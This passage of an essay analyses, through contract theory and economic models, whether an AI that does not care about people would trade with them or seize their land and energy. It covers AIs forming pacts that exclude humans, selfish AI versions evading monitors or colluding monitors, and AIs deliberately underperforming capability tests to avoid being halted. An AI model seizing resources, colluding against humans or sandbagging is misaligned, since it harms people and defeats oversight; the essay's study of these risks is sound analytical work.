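Sugden doubts that the game concerns mutual advantage even among people. He had described a similar scheme in which workers support a colleague who falls sick, and those who fail to contribute lose their right to support. The scheme still works if it also counts as members in good standing a few people who will never be able to contribute, but Sugden says that they and the contributors do not benefit each other. He thinks people would include them out of humanity, or because it is a small step from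 "everyone who is well should contribute" to "everyone who is well should contribute if they can". People may come to extend such rules in this way, but an AI that checked whether each contribution benefited it would have no reason to do so.

The article *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that a mutual advantage theory can never protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game answers this complaint, because a single example is enough to show that such protection is possible. The second is that the protection depends on circumstances. The game doesn't answer this one, because the protection still fails when an AI is self-sufficient.

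### Trust instead of bargaining

People with severe disabilities are the usual test case in this debate. In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) argue that bargaining is the wrong model for including them. They point out that the legal view of a contract as an exchange, in which each side must receive something, became dominant only in the nineteenth century. Under an older view, people could make a contract for any sufficient reason, including concern for someone else. Silvers and Francis therefore see the social contract as a project of building trust.

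Someone who cannot bargain may still be able to trust others and be trusted by them. On this account, people who give help need not get anything back directly from those who receive it. When a disabled person can safely rely on others, that person and those others all help strengthen the general confidence that makes cooperation possible, which benefits everyone who depends on the cooperative scheme.

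Eriksson doubts that this would persuade self-interested contributors. Disabled people are no more trusting than anybody else, and a society could get the same trust from people who also produce more than they use. She has a similar worry about the suggestion that contributors would protect people they love. Parents usually love a disabled child, but they may die first, and perhaps nobody else will take their place.

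These proposals could give an AI that relied on human institutions a reason not to rob people. For example, an AI that needed courts and banks to work well might want people to trust them, and so might avoid robbing even those who had nothing to sell. A self-sufficient AI needs neither the institutions nor the trust. Silvers and Francis could still criticise it for shutting out the weak if it lived within a human community, but that criticism is harder to make of an AI that never joined one.

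Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, is more optimistic about contractarianism in general. He argues that it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and decent treatment for many animals. But he also allows that some entities may have more moral standing than others. That might worry people hoping for protection from a far more capable AI, because they could have less standing than the AI.

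### Changing the terms of the contract

Rawls and Scanlon protect the weak by changing the situation in which the parties choose. *Contractualism and Animals* explains that the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own qualities, such as their intelligence. Rawls, as quoted by Lehning, says that the contract situation must correct for "the arbitrariness of the world". If AI systems were among the parties, nobody would know whether they were an AI or a human, so nobody could safely choose a rule that let the strongest take everything.

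As with Gauthier's ideal actor, this gives a real AI no self-interested reason to hold back, but Rawls did not expect self-interest to provide one. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* describes the contract as a procedure that relies on people's ability to recognise principles as reasonable. It quotes Rawls's requirement that the principles fit "our deeper understanding of ourselves and our aspirations", but an AI might understand those aspirations without having any of them.

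Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject if they shared the aim of reaching free agreement with others. People could reasonably reject a principle that let an AI take all their land because it was stronger. This comes closer than anything in Gauthier to explaining what the AI would do wrong, which is to treat people in a way it could not justify to them. But an AI that wanted only the land would not share the aim of reaching agreement, and Scanlon's test would not give it that aim.

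According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists like Scanlon base the equal moral status of persons on their capacity for rational agency. People have that capacity whether or not they can defend themselves or produce anything an AI wants. But this basis makes it hard for contractualists to account for the moral status of beings who lack the capacity. *Contractualism on animals (1)* argues that rational agents with no prior beliefs about the moral status of animals would not agree to give animals basic rights.

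An AI might try to use the same argument against people because they reason so much less well than it does. The argument would work only if moral status rose with reasoning ability. If moral status depends on being able to reason and give reasons at all, people have it no matter how much better the AI reasons. Contractualists could then say that the AI wrongs people by taking everything from them, even though Gauthier's theory would give the AI no reason to stop.

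## How much leverage must humans keep for an AI to gain more from trade than from taking?

Many AI systems would fall between one that cannot run the power stations it seizes and one that needs nobody. How such a system treats people depends on their leverage, which is what they can withhold from it or the losses they can impose on it. Two recent models give the amount of leverage people need to make trade better than taking for an AI that cares nothing for them and accepts no moral rule.

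### Buying zinc or stealing it

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it gains more by stealing because it pays nothing. Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time. He uses letters for the payoffs, but example numbers make the argument easier to follow.

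In the first setting, people can punish theft. Suppose the AI gains 4 if it buys the zinc and 10 if it steals it unpunished, but loses 6 if it steals it and people punish it. People lose 8 from an unpunished theft. If they would lose only 5 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it, and an AI that expects this will buy. If they would lose 12, they will put up with the theft, and the AI will steal.

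In the second setting, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If the local AI steals everything, it gets 10 this year and 2 a year once people have left. If it only skims, taking little enough that they stay, it gets 6 every year. Let S be the gain from stealing everything once, s the yearly gain afterwards, T the yearly gain from skimming, and δ the present value to the AI of one unit next year. Skimming pays when

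δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With these numbers, the AI skims if next year's zinc is worth at least half as much to it as this year's (δ ≥ 0.5).

In the third setting, people have nowhere to go. The AI still has a reason to leave them something, because people who expect to lose everything will produce less. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. The AI taxes people instead of robbing them, on the same condition as before. Thompson expects the AI to be patient, since software with backups has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its share to encourage people to produce more.

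In the last setting, the AI can take only once, so it has no reason to hold back in order to take more later. People therefore produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them, which is worth 4 to it, or pay them in advance for zinc worth 5 that they will make later. It pays in advance if the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

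| What people can still do | What the AI does if the condition holds | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Buys | Punishing costs people less than the theft |
| Move to a rival AI | Skims | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) |
| Produce less after a theft | Taxes | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) |
| Produce only for subsistence | Pays in advance | Value of ignoring people ≤ discounted value of the zinc |

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

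Avoiding that outcome is a minimal standard. The AI trades only in the first and last settings. In the other two, it always gains more by taking a little than by trading. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, and suggests that a patient owner would feed, treat and educate slaves as far as this raised their output. If an AI taxes a population and gives nothing in return, the population is worse off than it would be without the AI, and the AI is better off than it would be without the population. Gauthier's proviso forbids this, so a patient AI could hold back from seizing everything and still break the proviso every year.

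Thompson says people fare worse in each successive setting, but the last may be an exception. People who sell zinc on credit get the full price, while taxed people get nothing. However, this works only against an AI that wants what people have yet to make. People can withhold next year's zinc by refusing to work, but they can't withhold the land above the ore that way.

Taxing people is better for the AI only if it also gets more from them each year than it could by replacing them. Suppose its robots could extract 6 a year from the mines after a seizure, the same amount it would get by taxing the miners. Seizing the mines would also bring in 10 at the start, so even a very patient AI would gain more by seizing. If the robots could extract more than 6 a year, a more patient AI would have even more reason to seize. Thompson assumes that human output stays valuable, so his model cannot show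 what happens as that value falls.

### How independent can the AI become?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, lets the value of human cooperation fall to zero. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. The main quantities are:

- Capability (κ) is how much the AI produces towards its goal from each unit of resources.
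- Independence (θ) runs from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for a self-sufficient one.
- Alignment (α) is the weight it gives to people's welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1.
- The break-even share (x_h) is the share of resources that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

People can cooperate only if they get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, the AI's output per unit of resources falls from κ to κθ.

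People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how productive those resources are. Each extra piece of land or energy therefore adds less than the one before. Before AI, s was 1 and people had all the resources, so their payoff, which Mohseni calls b_H, was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them for the same payoff, so x_h is 0.2.

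Suppose an AI doesn't care about people and has a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.6. By itself, with all the resources, it produces 6. If it leaves people the 20% of resources they need and they cooperate, it produces 8. It would leave them up to 40%, at which point its output falls back to 6. An AI with the same capability but an independence of 0.9 produces 9 by itself and would leave people at most 10%, half of what they need.

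In general, an AI without care gives people at most 1 − θ. Exchange can therefore keep people above their pre-AI position, and leave the AI better off too, only if

θ < 1 − max(x_h, the minimum that sustains human labour).

The table assumes that AI has made resources five times as productive and that sustaining human labour takes 5% of them.

| Independence (θ) | Most the AI would leave people | People's payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
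|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.39 |
| 1 | Nothing | 0 |

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. If capability rose from 10 to 1,000, the AI would produce a hundred times as much with or without people, so it would still give up the same share for their help. Higher human productivity makes the condition easier to meet, but only up to a point. If resources became 100 times as productive, people would need 1% of them to live as well as before, but the AI's independence would still have to stay below 0.95 because sustaining human labour takes 5%.

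People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. Let γ be the output they could destroy if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything. The most that an AI that doesn't care about people would give them rises to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI were fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output to keep the 20% they need. This gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Destroying five units of output would eliminate half of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, but a twentieth of what an AI with a capability of 100 could.

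In Gauthier's theory, a settlement that rests on threats alone can count as people preying on the AI. Suppose people use a threat to keep 25% of the resources that a fully independent AI would otherwise take. They are better off than they were before AI, and the AI has only three quarters of what it would have without them, so they meet Gauthier's two conditions for predation. The exception for avoiding a loss of their own could justify the first 20%, but not the rest. This result depends on Mohseni's baseline for the AI, which does not account for the fact that people made it. With a baseline of zero, people would not be preying on it.

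### A possible deal and a good one

Keeping the AI's independence below the limit makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. Mohseni assumes that bargaining starts from the disagreement point, which may be worse for people than never having met the AI. Suppose a breakdown in talks would halve people's pre-AI payoff to 0.32. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer or act faster, would offer them just enough to match that, about 8% of the resources. It could do this even if its independence were zero, meaning it could produce nothing without them.

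Gauthier's proviso was meant to prevent predation before a bargain, but Mohseni's AI has no reason to accept it. In one simulated path, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, and people fall below their pre-AI position when its independence is about 0.34, well below that path's limit of 0.67. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but an AI that did not care about people agreed to one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

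When Mohseni's AI has strong bargaining power and low independence, it behaves much like Thompson's taxing monopolist, leaving people enough to keep them working and taking the rest. Thompson judges this result by whether people escape total confiscation, and Mohseni by whether they do at least as well as before AI. They disagree more deeply about what happens later. Thompson's AI keeps taxing people for as long as it is patient, while Mohseni's leaves them nothing once it can do their work itself.

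### Comparative advantage

Thompson and others who expect human work to keep its value rely on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. Salib and Goldstein (2026) illustrate it with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. An AI that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason.

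Whether an AI would gain more from trade than from taking depends on what it is short of. Suppose a robot needs one unit of energy and an hour of chip time to repair a server, while a human technician needs three units of energy for food, heating and transport, and no chip time. An AI short of chips would hire the technician and save the hour of chip time for more valuable work. An AI short of energy would send the robot. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

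The distinction between chips and energy may not last. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise optimistic about human work, allowed that starving people to make more AI could be profitable if energy can be turned into computing power. An AI that could build chip factories would eventually be limited by energy and materials, which people also need, rather than by chips.

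Mohseni also points out that comparative advantage shows only that human work adds something, which means θ is less than 1. If that work adds 5% to the AI's output and people need 20% of the resources, the AI would not pay them enough to keep them as well off as they were before AI. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles spread, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

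### Contract and property rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein want to make peaceful trade more attractive by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They focus on systems of roughly human ability and leave aside any that could reliably overpower humanity.

They start from a game in which people and an AI can attack or ignore each other. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court able to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. If each sale is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 sales each side has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

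That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of sales needed, but it could also keep the total from ever reaching 5,000. If the AI values each sale 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000 to it, so it does better by attacking. In this example, the AI gains more from trade only if it discounts each sale by less than 0.06%.

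Trade is also stable only if neither side knows in advance how many rounds there will be, as Salib and Goldstein accept. Suppose both sides know that human work will be worthless after the 2,000th sale. Near that point, the AI would gain more by attacking than from the few sales that remained. People who foresaw this would have reason to attack earlier, and the AI would have reason to attack before they did. Salib and Goldstein also accept that these rights would do little good once human comparative advantage ran out. They advise against giving AI systems rights to improve or copy themselves, because a sudden increase in an AI's power could change the payoffs.

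They support their argument with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less interfaith violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that trade can make peace more attractive, but none of these groups could do without human labour, so we can infer little from them about an AI that expected to do without it.

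Mohseni's main reply is that property law could protect people who had lost their leverage only if something enforced it against the AI. The enforcer could be another AI, in which case people would depend on how much that AI cared about them, or it could be a restraint built into the first AI, which would be a form of alignment.

### Which people have the leverage?

An AI might depend heavily on human labour without depending on any particular person. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what it needs, competition leaves each group with only what it would get if talks failed. Suppose either of two towns could maintain an AI's data centres, and each would be left with 3 units if talks failed. If one asks for 10, the other can offer to do the work for 9, and they keep undercutting each other until they reach 3. This happens however valuable the work is to the AI, unless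 the towns bargain together.

Rival AIs bidding for human help would raise its price, but never above 1 − θ, the full value of that help to an AI. Copies of one model might not bid against each other.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the computing supply chain. They stay above their pre-AI level until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if it does not care about them at all. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when independence is only 0.5. Mohseni traces this gap to two assumptions, that the majority have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority had the elite's figures for both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. But the assumptions are plausible for people an AI can easily replace, and the owners of a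 chip factory might use their leverage only for themselves.

### Treaties and battles

In the settlement of North America, a stronger party had to choose between buying and taking. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), the standard economic account, models settlers and Indian tribes with competing claims to land as deciding whether to press those claims, and then whether to negotiate or fight. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. Warfare became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west.

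One explanation is that fighting became less of a burden for the people who wanted the land. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's account of the research, which says that before the 1840s settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, so they tended to look for peaceful solutions. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Then the Mexican War produced a standing army, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The American Conservative dates the important change to after the Civil War and adds that the nomadic tribes of the Plains were harder to trade with because they found it harder to enforce claims to particular land.

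The Independent Institute reports that Indian tribes had received some $800 million for land by the twentieth century. But *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on the treaties, concludes that the US government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid. Koons's bargainers likewise give the better fighter a larger share without fighting.

The history bears more on Mohseni's γ, the damage the weaker side can do, than on independence, since settlers mainly wanted land. It suggests that people should watch who would pay for a seizure. An AI that had to build and risk its own machines to seize a mine might prefer to buy it, but it would have less reason to buy if it could get a government to evict the owners at public expense.

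### When leverage runs out

Once an AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, only its care for them can keep them at their pre-AI level. Leaving them the share x_h costs it κx_h of its own output and gives people a payoff of b_H. The AI weights its own loss by 1 − α and people's gain by α, so it needs an alignment of at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

With x_h at 0.2, this comes to 0.76 for a capability of 10 and 0.97 for a capability of 100. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would need more, about 0.84 and 0.98. Mohseni warns that the exact figures depend on the units for each side's payoff. The more robust result is that the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's.

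Economic growth might prevent this by letting people live on fewer resources. If human productivity rises from 5 to 50 as capability rises from 10 to 100, x_h falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the requirement stays at 0.76. But growth does not give an AI that doesn't care about people a reason to leave them even 2%. There is also a physical limit to how little land, food and energy people can live on.

The AI must also care about the right thing. Suppose its alignment is 0.8, above the 0.76 threshold, but it has learned to care about a measure that reflects people's welfare only half as strongly as it should. By Mohseni's formula, it would bargain like an AI with an alignment of 0.67, which is below the threshold.

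Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI whom Mohseni cites, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who control very little are unlikely to get in its way, and those who want only a comfortable life may need few resources. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get all it wants without taking what people have, people can keep their pre-AI standard of living even when the AI gains nothing from them. This is a good reason to expect peace from an AI with limited goals.

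Weakness gives people little protection from an AI with open-ended goals, however, because they still occupy land and use energy. Farmers clear forests because they want the land, even though the animals there do nothing to obstruct them. The AI would not need to attack people, since it could outbid them for land and energy. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop polluting, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse. But he also supposes that this AI has no interest in the resources people hold, so it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

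People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. Mohseni finds that keeping that ability requires some care even from an AI with limited goals, and more care as correction becomes more likely, because the AI then has more to lose by allowing it.

Competition between AI systems can erode this care. Suppose some versions leave 20% of their resources to people, selfish versions leave nothing, and each version spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 30% of the selfish versions and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%. This is less than the 20% that the caring versions give up, so the selfish versions spread faster. Monitors would have to catch more than 40% of the selfish versions to remove that advantage. The penalty can be any loss, including a developer retiring the model or customers leaving it.

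If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the result depends on how many versions are already selfish. Suppose the monitors would catch 80% of cases if they were all honest. Selfish versions then die out if they start as less than half of the population, but take over if they start as more than half, because too few honest monitors remain. Generous versions cannot make up for selfish ones indefinitely, since each gift leaves them with fewer resources for their own growth.

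### How dependent is AI on people now?

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people, but does not estimate θ for any existing system. Writing in November 2026, Mohseni assumes that people still have leverage, and names two developments that would end AI's dependence on them: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

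For now, AI depends on people more for physical work than for thinking. In June 2026, Salib and Goldstein wrote that people were still far better at most tasks involving complicated real objects, such as folding laundry. They expected AI to overtake people at some physical tasks soon. The laundry robots they cite date from 2022 and 2024, so people's lead may already be smaller than their example suggests. In an earlier draft, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they also observe that AI systems need computing power to pursue any goal and that people own all the computers.

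Ownership gives people less leverage than it seems to, because an AI that seized a data centre would have its chips whoever owned them. It would still need someone to repair the servers, keep the power stations running and eventually make new chips. How much it depended on people would vary with how long it had to operate. A data centre might run for a day with nobody in the building, but replacing its chips over ten years would require a working factory and everyone who supplies it. An AI planning a permanent seizure would have to plan for the longer period.

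While AI still depends on people, they may be able to halt the development of more independent systems. Mohseni shows that they would do so if they expected a worse deal afterwards, even when both sides could gain from continuing. To avoid this, the AI could promise people a good share later, but it would have no self-interested reason to keep the promise once it no longer needed them. A constrained maximizer would keep it anyway. An AI that needs people's permission to become more capable therefore has a reason to become a constrained maximizer, provided that people can tell whether it is one.

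A partly aligned AI may make people more likely to halt a transition that could benefit both sides. In Mohseni's example, they halt such a transition in 65% of cases when the AI does not care about them, and in 86% when its alignment is 0.8. The more caring AI gives them a better deal now, so they have more to lose by going ahead. The halting ends entirely only when the AI's alignment is above about 0.995.

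People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to do badly in tests on purpose. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and testers catch 30% of AIs that hide their ability. Hiding is then worth up to 7, so the AI hides if the downsides of hiding amount to less than that. In Mohseni's model, aligned and misaligned systems both have this incentive, so catching an AI hiding its ability does not show which kind it is. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. An AI's dependence on humans may be easier to check, because an AI can fail a test on purpose more easily than it can hide a chip factory that runs without workers.

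## Could AI systems keep the proviso among themselves and leave humans out?

Two AIs of similar strength would have both of Narveson's motives for limiting what they do to each other, because each could prey on the other and gain from working with it. They might have neither motive to limit what they do to people. AIs could therefore agree to respect one another's holdings and leave people's unprotected. Under Gauthier's theory, they would have reason to keep that agreement but no reason to extend it to people.

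Suppose two AIs, East and West, hold 40 units each and people hold 20. If the AIs raid each other, fighting leaves each with 30. If they keep the proviso between themselves and trade, each has 45, which is 15 more. People can neither hurt them nor add to what they produce. If East and West also divide people's 20 units, each has 55 without having preyed on the other.

The proviso protects only co-operators. When East and West negotiated, East therefore could not count units it had stolen from West as its own, but it could count the ten it had taken from people. Each AI could also argue, like the milder of Hubin and Lambeth's two slave owners, that people would have lost everything to the other AI anyway.

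A pact between the AIs would also make people easier to rob. While the AIs are rivals, East has to hold some strength back in case West attacks, and people may be able to take their work to whichever AI lets them keep more. A pact not to attack each other or compete for people's work would remove both obstacles.

### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might find a closed agreement easier to make than people would, because they could inspect each other first. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a one-off prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that each receive the other's source code before choosing. For example, each program might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

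A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, and two copies form a program equilibrium. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains that replacing either program with a different one would lower that player's payoff. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the two defect against each other.

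FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove, from a standard set of axioms called Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find that the other was going to cooperate, and would cooperate too, so the statement would be true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

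*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, explains that two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. It also reports that researchers have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. That earns it 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues treat this as a defect and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot works as follows:

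1. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is none, it defects.
2. It looks for a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. If there is none, it defects.
3. If it finds both proofs, it cooperates.

The second step checks that the opponent's cooperation is conditional. It uses the first step's axioms plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this extra axiom to establish that another PrudentBot passes the second step. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, but if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot will cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the axiom has to be added.

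| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The same program written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot therefore cooperates with programs that would refuse to cooperate with a cheat, and exploits those that would not refuse. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks they owe it anything in return.

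People would refuse to deal with a known thief, so they are not CooperateBots. But to pass the second step, they would need to tell an honest AI from a dishonest one before acting, and the AI would need to be able to prove that they would act on the difference. People who could not read an AI's code might have to trust every AI or none. PrudentBot would exploit them if they trusted every AI and would have no reason to cooperate if they trusted none.

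PrudentBots also don't penalize each other for exploiting CooperateBot, which always cooperates. PrudentBot checks how another program treats PrudentBot and DefectBot, but not how it treats CooperateBot. Someone could write a program that refused to cooperate with anything that exploits CooperateBot, since, as Barasz and colleagues point out, a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. But a self-interested AI would need a reason to adopt such a rule.

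These theorems show that cooperation of this kind is possible, but they don't show that it is practical. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and warn that the computations might take impossibly long. It would also be much harder to prove things about an advanced AI built on a neural network than about a ten-line program.

### Contracts for dominating others

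Human groups have not needed to read anyone's code to make agreements that exclude others. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that the social contract of classical political theory, in which free and equal individuals agree to form a state, depended on an unspoken agreement among men about their power over women, who were not parties to it. Women could enter a marriage contract, but its terms placed them under a husband's authority.

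The philosopher Charles Mills extended the idea in *The Racial Contract* (1997). He described an agreement among white people to treat one another as equals and everyone else as less than full persons, whose land and labour they could take. Mills thought this contract described the history of conquest, slavery and colonial rule better than philosophers' ideal contract did.

A pact among AIs could be worse for outsiders than past pacts among men or among white people. Men wanted women's work and planters wanted slaves' work, so they had a reason to keep the people they dominated alive. Self-sufficient AIs would have no such reason. Men and white people also had to maintain false beliefs about the people they excluded, who could reason, organise and fight as well as they could. AIs might actually be better than humans at all three.

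Members of the racial contract had secure property among themselves. In the American South before the Civil War, a planter could buy land, borrow against it and leave it to his children under well-developed property law, and the same law let him own people. This history gives some reason to doubt that AIs would endanger their own property by robbing people.

### Hanson's argument from shared law

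In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they care mainly that the locals obey the law and respect their savings. Hanson argues that people could prosper in the same way if robots used one law to keep the peace among themselves and with people.

He explains why robots would keep to that law in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post about the philosopher David Chalmers. People could save for old age through retirement contracts and pay younger generations to stay loyal to them. Once such contracts were deeply established, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear that contract law as a whole would break down. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for trade, this argument does not depend on human labour having any value.

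Katja Grace argues in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Under law, the members of a very large group have committed to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Grace gives two reasons why this commitment lasts, neither of which depends on human kindness. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority before somebody reports the plot, and those who join that majority set a precedent that makes it easier for others to rob them.

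East's holdings show how large the second risk has to be to deter it. East holds 40 units and would have 50 after taking half of what people own, but the precedent could lead others to take everything East has. East does better to leave people alone if the seizure would create more than a 20% chance of losing everything. If people held only 2 units and each AI held 49, East would gain just one unit, and a chance above 2% would deter it. The argument therefore works best when people own very little compared with the AIs, which is how Hanson imagines a rich future.

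Guive Assadi gives a modern version in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaskans own about $1 trillion of property, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then worry about being next. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he adds that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

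The Russian case is weaker evidence than it looks from these figures. Russia was fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed, including peasants. Taking property only from people who no longer produced anything might not frighten anyone else into stopping work. Filan makes a similar point about Alaska. An ordinary American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but a highly capable AI may have no reason to imagine being in a human's.

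### Drawing a line around the AIs

The main reply to Hanson is that AIs could respect property among themselves without respecting ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen. Nobody who sees this concludes that the farmer steals from neighbours. Similarly, West could watch East take people's mines and still trust East not to take its own.

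Grace had already recognised that a clear boundary between AIs and humans would weaken both mechanisms she describes. If everyone expects AIs to side with AIs, nobody has to organise a risky conspiracy, because each AI can join the seizure knowing that the others will. The AIs also have less reason to fear that they will be next if no equally obvious boundary divides them from one another, because the seizure then looks like a special case.

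AIs could use the law to take people's property. In a comment beneath *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. They would subsidise every creature already alive that needed oxygen, but any born later would have to pay the market price. No AI would have broken a contract, and each could still rely on the courts to enforce its own contracts.

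AIs may also have better ways to judge one another than by how they treat people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. If West can check directly whether East plans to rob it, West learns little from East's conduct towards people. People could not safely join such arrangements, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

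Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Less sophisticated parties might not be able to check the design at all. Those parties would include weak AIs as well as people, so a pact based on inspection might exclude some AIs too.

| Condition for membership | AIs with reason to worry |
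|---|---|
| Being an AI | None at first, unless members expect the condition to become stricter |
| Producing something other members want | Those that newer models will replace |
| Being able to inspect other members and be inspected | Those too simple to check the strongest |

Even the first condition could be hard to apply if people and AIs were thoroughly mixed. Grace suggests that a wide range of robots and robot-human combinations would obscure the boundary between people and AIs, and she warns against giving them separate laws. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, because it would give all AIs a shared grievance against people.

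### Would the line hold?

Differences in strength give some AIs a reason to protect people. On AXRP, Assadi imagines weak A models, stronger B models and the strongest C models. If the B and C models propose to take everything from people because people are useless, the A models can see that they will one day be in the same position, useless but still owning what they earned earlier. By this reasoning, an AI that expects newer models to overtake it should oppose any rule that lets useful agents take property from useless ones.

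An AI might escape this fate through upgrades. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too, and Filan replies that designers can build AIs to be easy to improve, whereas brains did not evolve to be. Filan seems right that AIs would be easier to upgrade, and an AI that expected upgrades to keep it useful would have less reason to worry about how people are treated.

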